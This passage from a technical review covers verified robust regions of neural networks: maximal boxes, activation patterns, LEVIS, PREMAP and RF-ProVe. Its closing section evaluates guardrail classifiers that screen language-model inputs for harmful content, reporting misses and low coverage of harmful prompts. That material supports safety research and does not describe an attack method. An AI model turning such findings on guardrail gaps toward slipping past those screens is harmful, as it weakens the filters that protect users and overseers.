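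Even within one family, the result can depend on the measure of size. For the neural network on the Glass dataset, the second pass that Rocha Filho and colleagues added raised coverage by 72.60% but total width by only about 1%. Reporting both the average diameter and the geometric mean would at least show whether a method's lead depends on the measure it optimises.

The time limit should cover the whole search, with every method run on the same hardware. The earlier methods stop after a few minutes at most, so they could use the rest of an hour to try new starting points or to expand their boxes one bound at a time with a complete verifier. A plot of box size against time would be more useful than a single limit, because the faster method may have the larger box after one minute and the slower one after an hour.

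Finally, a fair comparison must run the methods on the same networks and inputs. Adversarial training alone more than doubled the size ratio of symmetric boxes to uniform balls on the MNIST networks that Liu and colleagues tested. Averages over 50 inputs can hide inputs where the method with the smaller average finds the larger box. Reporting the ratio for each input would reveal these cases and show whether a few inputs with very wide boxes account for most of the gain.

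## What a larger verified box does and does not show

A larger verified box contains more inputs, but the additional ones may not include any that the network will receive in use. Most points in a box around an image are noisy versions of that image.

### Coverage of new inputs

Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found that verified neighbourhoods of training images of handwritten digits covered none of the test images. Even the two most similar images of a digit, measured by the largest difference in any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, were much further apart than 0.05, the largest half-width in the 2021 verification competition.

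One of their examples shows why larger uniform balls would not help. A test image of a 1 is 0.53 away from its closest training image, but an adversarial example that the network classifies as an 8 is only 0.2 away from the same training image. Any uniform ball around the training image that contains the test image therefore also contains the adversarial example.

An asymmetric box might include the test image, because it can extend far in the pixels where the two images differ and stay narrow elsewhere. But the box contains a new image only if all 784 pixels are within their ranges. If each pixel had a 99% chance of being in range, independently of the others, the box would contain only 0.04% of new images. Real pixels are not independent, so this is a rough guide. However, even the boxes for the Ionosphere data, which has only 34 features, contained hardly any data points besides the input.

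Geng and colleagues instead describe a region by the states of the network's hidden units. A neural activation pattern lists some ReLUs that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the rest free. The region consists of all inputs that produce these states, however far apart they are. To find a pattern for a digit, Geng and colleagues run the network on the digit's training images. They list a ReLU as active if it is active for at least a share δ of the images, and inactive if it is active for at most 1 − δ. They then use the verifier Marabou to try to prove that the network gives the right class to every input with this pattern. The listed ReLUs make the proof easier because Marabou doesn't have to split on them.

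A lower δ puts more ReLUs on the list, so fewer images follow the pattern. For the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, the counts are:

| δ | Test images that follow the pattern |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 |
| 0.99 | 959 |
| 0.95 | 456 |
| 0.90 | 126 |

Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible input with the δ = 0.99 pattern as a 1. This pattern covers 84% of the test images of that digit. The δ = 1 pattern covers 99%, but it also includes adversarial examples.

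An activation pattern does not give limits for the features, so checking whether an image belongs to the region requires running the network and looking at its hidden units. Patterns also exclude adversarial examples without making the network any more robust to them. Geng and colleagues took seven digit images that had adversarial examples within 0.05. When they considered only points that follow the pattern for δ = 0.99, six of the seven passed at a half-width of 0.3, because their adversarial examples don't follow the pattern.

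*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removes unnecessary ReLUs from the list. A pattern is minimal if dropping any one requirement makes the proof fail. A minimal pattern is the counterpart of a maximal box, since dropping a requirement enlarges the region just as moving a bound outward does. The basic algorithm drops one requirement at a time and restores it if the proof fails. One pass is enough to reach a minimal pattern, and the order in which the algorithm tries the requirements determines which of several minimal patterns it finds. As with two bounds in MaRVeL, an adversarial example that violates two requirements doesn't show which one has to stay.

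Results on ACAS Xu illustrate the gain for the region of head-on encounters where the advice is a weak left turn. Neighbourhoods of three reference points covered 4.23% of this region, while a pattern shared by the three points covered 10.61%. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36%, and dropping unnecessary requirements raised this to 32.43%, which left about two thirds of the region without a guarantee.

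### What the sides of a maximal box add

A check at a fixed radius returns a verdict and perhaps one counterexample. A maximal box also shows where the verdict changes as each bound moves. In the two-feature run of MaRVeL, the final box was [0.065, 0.878] × [0.649, 1] around the input (0.075, 0.93). The first feature can rise by about 0.8 while the second takes any value from 0.649 to 1, which no uniform ball around this input could show.

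A maximal box covers the full range of every feature the classifier ignores, so if a feature's bound stops before the edge of the domain, the classifier must use that feature. The same reasoning supports the ranges in inflated explanations.

The position of a bound is harder to interpret, because the other features vary too. In the example, the lower bound of the first feature is only 0.01 below the input's value. But in the adversarial example that prevented a lower bound, the second feature is 0.28 below its input value as well, so lowering the first feature alone may not change the class.

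A narrow range also doesn't prove that a feature is more important than one with a wide range. A classifier with the boundary x_1 + x_2 = 1 treats the two features identically. But around the input (0, 0), the maximal box [−1, 1] × [−1, 0] gives the first feature twice the range of the second, and the maximal box [−1, 0] × [−1, 1] gives the second twice the range of the first. Heatmaps of interval widths have the same weakness. A ranking of features would be more convincing if it held across several maximal boxes around the same input.

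Ren and colleagues use the term "verdict boundary" differently, to mean the number of ReLUs the verifier has to fix on each path through its tree of cases before the proof succeeds. These numbers are depths in the proof and do not identify input features.

Their search relies on the verifier's lower bound on the margin rising along each path. For four of the five networks they tested, there were no drops in the bound on more than 97% of the paths, but for the fifth, a digit classifier with four hidden layers, this was true of only 72%. The exceptions cannot make a proof wrong, but a poor estimate of the depth can increase the running time. In the worst case, the faster of their two methods took 16.7% longer than α,β-CROWN. A large depth shows that a proof was difficult, which can result from loose bounds or a nearby decision boundary.

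### The rest of the robust region

The inputs that share a class rarely form a box. In the earlier example where the class changes only if both features exceed 0.5, the original class occupies an L-shaped region with an area of 3.75. The two maximal boxes around the input each have an area of 3, and both are needed to cover the region. With the slanted boundary x_1 + x_2 = 1, the region has an area of 3.5 and the largest box covers 2.25. More boxes can cover more of the region, but no finite number can cover all of it. If the region has separate parts, no robust box can extend from one to another.

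**Moving the centre.** Chehade, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEVIS*, start with a uniform ball around the input and let its centre move. Their first algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find the adversarial example nearest to the centre. Its distance is the radius of the largest robust ball there.
2. Find further adversarial points in pairs, along directions parallel and perpendicular to the first.
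3. Move the centre to the average of these points.

The algorithm stops when the radius hardly changes. Suppose a classifier with a single input feature gives the right class for values from 0 to 0.5, and the input is 0.3. The largest ball around the input runs from 0.1 to 0.5. The average of the two boundary points, 0 and 0.5, is 0.25, and the ball around that point covers the whole range.

Chehade and colleagues prove that, in a bounded region, the balls converge to one that touches the boundary in at least two nearly opposite places. This ball may not be a maximal box. In a rectangular region 1 wide and 10 long, for example, the ball stops growing at a width of 1, although a box could extend over the full length. The steps also don't require the ball to contain the original input, so the final ball may be in a different part of the region.

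On a three-input network that predicts power flows in a small electricity grid, the final balls had 3 to 9 times the radius of those from two fixed-centre methods. One of these methods computed the exact radius, and the other used a simple lower bound.

Their second algorithm builds a union of many balls by repeatedly placing a new centre just inside the surface of the current ball and adding the largest robust ball around that centre. Chehade and colleagues report that most of the balls for handwritten digits had a radius below 0.07, but radii alone don't show how much of the robust region the union covers. With a faster solver, finding one nearest adversarial example took 1.34 seconds for a digit classifier with 894 neurons and 5.96 seconds for a CIFAR-10 classifier of the same size.

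**Unions of polytopes.** In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) aim to describe the preimage of an output, meaning all the inputs in a chosen box for which the network gives that output. Like the gradient searches, PREMAP uses linear lower bounds on the margin. It keeps the part of the box where the bound is at least 0, whereas an ordinary verifier takes the bound's minimum over the whole box and fails if that is negative. The part PREMAP keeps is a polytope, a region with flat sides that need not be parallel to the axes. It then splits the box, calculates tighter bounds for each piece and joins the resulting polytopes.

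For example, in the two-neuron network from earlier, parallel lines over the whole domain from −4 to 4 give a lower bound of 1 − x/2, so PREMAP could immediately keep everything from −4 to 2. After a split at x = 0, the bounds are exact in both halves, and the regions kept in the two halves together cover the domain.

Every point in PREMAP's union of polytopes is certain to have the required output. PREMAP uses sampling to estimate coverage, the share of the preimage's volume that the union fills. On four-input networks for a vertical collision-avoidance system, PREMAP averaged 90.8% coverage with 15 polytopes in 10.8 seconds. An exact method needed 131 polytopes and 6,363 seconds.

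For a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 100 units, Zhang and colleagues started from uniform balls around an image and aimed for 75% coverage:

| Half-width | Polytopes | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 100% | 3.2 |
| 0.07 | 40 | 75.6% | 29.0 |
| 0.08 | 290 | 75.1% | 218.5 |
| 0.09 | 563 | 75.1% | 365.6 |

With 784 features, a ball with half-width 0.06 has about 10^−52 of the volume of a ball with half-width 0.07, so a union could cover 75.6% of the larger ball and leave out the whole smaller one, including the original image. Even 100% coverage doesn't prove that the ball is robust, because a sample can miss a small region of adversarial examples.

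On a digit task with half-width 0.04, the yes-or-no verifier α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds. PREMAP took 3 seconds to produce two polytopes that, based on sampling, appeared to cover the whole ball.

PREMAP can also show which features matter. Zhang and colleagues let the pixels in a small patch take any value and fixed all the others, so the box had zero width outside the patch. A 4 by 4 patch in the centre of the image reached only 42.7% coverage with 678 polytopes, while a larger 7 by 7 patch in a corner reached 86.1% with seven polytopes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the central pixels have more influence on the output.

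**Unions of boxes with a tolerated error.** Exact preimages are #P-hard to compute, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues therefore accept a small error in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2026). Their method, RF-ProVe, runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains decision trees on the results. Each tree divides the domain into boxes, and RF-ProVe takes those in which all the training points have the required output and tests them with new random points.

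If less than a share R of a box has the required output, the chance that n random test points all have it is below R^n. To keep this chance below δ, the test needs at least ln δ / ln R points. With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, that is 1,379 points. If all of them have the required output, at least 99.5% of the box's volume has it too, with 99.9% confidence.

On a network with eight inputs that guides one aircraft into formation with another, RF-ProVe reached 90.08% coverage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds. PREMAP stopped at 78.7% after 656 seconds and 1,002 polytopes. RF-ProVe's measured error was 0.3%, compared with 3.43% when Marzari and colleagues skipped the test with new points.

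A box that meets a 0.5% error tolerance can still contain a large unsafe region. With eight features, a smaller box half as wide in every feature takes up about 0.4% of the larger box's volume. The network could misclassify every point in the smaller box, including the one someone cares about, and the larger box would still meet the tolerance.

Marzari and colleagues also prove a coverage guarantee, but it requires far more training points than they used. With eight features and their trees of depth 5, it requires more than 10^15 points. Their coverage figures are therefore estimates from samples, as PREMAP's are.

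The approaches compare as follows:

| Source | Region | Guarantee | Scale of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen | One box that contains the input | Every point has the input's class | 3,072 features, without proof that the boxes are maximal |
| Chehade and colleagues | One uniform ball or a union of them | Every point is safe if the solver finds the nearest adversarial example | 3 features for the moving centre, 784 for unions |
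| Zhang and colleagues | Separate polytopes | Every point has the required output | 784 features, within a small ball |
| Marzari and colleagues | Boxes that may overlap | At least 99.5% of each box has the required output, with 99.9% confidence | 8 features |

Marzari and colleagues left out images because they consider preimages more meaningful when each feature has a clear interpretation. For systems with such features, a union of polytopes can show how much of the operating range is safe. A maximal box describes only the region around one input, but its list of limits is much easier to read than hundreds of polytopes.

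### Robust does not mean correct

A network gives the same classification to every input in a robust box, but that classification may be wrong. If a network classifies every image as a 7, its maximal box around any image is the whole domain, the largest box possible, even though the network is useless.

Trained networks have less extreme versions of this problem. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that they could change the class-specific content of almost any handwritten digit or ImageNet photograph without changing the network's hidden activations. They traced the problem partly to cross-entropy, the standard training objective, which doesn't force a network to use all the features that bear on the class.

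An invariance-based adversarial example changes the true class of an input but not the network's prediction, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. A robust box can contain many of them. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found such examples within the small distances used to define robustness. Classifiers trained to be robust within a fixed distance were more vulnerable to them than undefended classifiers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) confirmed the problem by showing that these robust classifiers misclassified many of the altered digits, as judged by human labellers. The wider boxes of adversarially trained networks are therefore harder to interpret, because some of the extra width may cover changes to the input that should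 have changed the prediction.

Accuracy limits how large robust boxes can be, because boxes around two inputs with different predicted classes cannot overlap. If pixels run from 0 to 1, every uniform ball with half-width 0.5 contains the plain grey image, so a network that distinguishes the digits cannot have robust balls of that size around all of them. But this argument only helps near known inputs, and a box can still cross a true class boundary where there are no data.

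A box also helps people look for such errors. They can check whether a labelled example of another class lies inside it with one comparison per feature, and they can inspect images from its far corners. The labels need checking too. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that follows their verified pattern for the digit 1, and note that such images also look alike to people.

If experts can say how far each feature may move without changing the true class, the search can use those limits as the edges of the domain. Every point in the resulting box then has the right class, provided the limits hold when all the features move together. For images, nobody has a complete list of such limits. Geng and colleagues argue that specifying the inputs correctly is no easier than programming the classifier by hand.

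### Keeping a positive margin

The sides of a maximal box lie where the margin is close to 0, so they are especially vulnerable to the rounding errors and solver tolerances described earlier.

Chehade and colleagues' faster solver can return a ball that contains an adversarial example. It first solves a continuous version of the problem, which settles most ReLUs as active or inactive, and then runs a mixed-integer program for the rest. It finds the nearest adversarial example only if the settled states are correct. If it returns one farther away, the radius is too large and the ball contains the nearer example. On the digit classifier, the reported gap to the optimum was 0.004. If that gap is a distance, it is about 6% of a radius of 0.07, and a larger share of a smaller radius.

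A simple precaution is to require a verified margin of at least μ > 0 throughout the box. If rounding changes each score of the deployed network by at most η, it can reduce the margin by up to 2η, by lowering the score of the right class and raising another. If the verifier's lower bound on the margin is also too high by at most τ, the box is robust for the deployed network if μ > 2η + τ.

Estimating η takes some care because rounding errors accumulate. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds each operation by up to about 6 × 10^−8 of its result. In a unit that adds 784 products, the errors can reach about 5 × 10^−5 of the sum of the products' absolute values, and later layers can magnify them. The actual error is usually much smaller, so a μ that covers the worst case makes the box somewhat smaller than necessary.

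How much smaller the box is depends on how steeply the scores change. If the margin falls by g for each unit that a feature moves, the bound stops about μ / g before the decision boundary. With the boundary x_1 + x_2 = 1, μ = 0.001 and g = 1, the upper bounds add up to 0.999 instead of 1. If the margin fell a hundred times more slowly, they would add up to 0.9. The value of μ has to be compared with the numerical error on the same scale, because multiplying all the scores by 100 makes every margin 100 times as large without changing any decision.

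Requiring a margin of at least μ also ensures that maximal boxes exist, which requiring a strictly positive margin does not. A box that is maximal for the chosen μ may still be able to grow without changing the class, but the margin would then fall below μ somewhere in the box.

### Boxes fitted to data

A box can also be built from a set of examples, as in the safeNLP benchmark, instead of grown from one input. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Red-Teaming* for guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. They trained three such classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to detect toxic text.

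Small numerical changes to a text have no clear meaning, so the researchers defined their boxes in the network's last hidden layer. They ran each classifier on 10,000 harmful prompts, rotated the coordinates so that a box would fit the resulting points closely, and took the smallest box containing them. They also tried several smaller boxes around clusters of points.

Only a linear function and a sigmoid, which converts the result into a score between 0 and 1, come after this layer. The lowest value before the sigmoid is therefore

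z_min = min(w_1 l_1, w_1 u_1) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b,

where w_i are the weights and b is a constant. This formula is exact and takes a fraction of the work of verifying a whole network. It guarantees nothing about the layers before it, which turn a prompt into a point.

Every configuration of boxes failed for all three classifiers. Kezins and colleagues describe this as proof of safety holes, but a fitted box can fail even if the classifier catches every harmful prompt. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the classifier flags a point if x_1 + x_2 − 0.5 is positive. It flags both points, but the smallest box around them also contains (0, 0), which it doesn't flag and which perhaps no prompt produces. Kezins and colleagues cannot convert their counterexamples back into text to check whether any prompt produces them.

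The classifier made real errors on some of the prompts used to build the boxes. Some scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below the flagging thresholds of 0.13 to 0.80. A box around all 10,000 points includes these prompts, so it had to fail verification. Running the classifier on the prompts was enough to show this.

They also replaced the boxes with a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the same points. The probability that a point drawn from the mixture scores above the threshold was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised this probability to 100%, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 70.5% because it flagged many more harmless texts.

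These boxes also missed many new examples. For the Llama classifier, a single box fitted to 9,900 harmful prompts contained only 23% of 100 other harmful prompts, and using several boxes raised this to at most 28%. The classifier was 98.5% accurate, so it recognised many harmful prompts that the boxes missed.

Growing a box from one correctly flagged prompt would avoid the failed checks. Because the last step is linear, a maximal box in the hidden layer would be easy to calculate once the layer's values have limits. The classifier would flag every point in this box by construction, so the useful result would be the share of other harmful prompts that the box contains.
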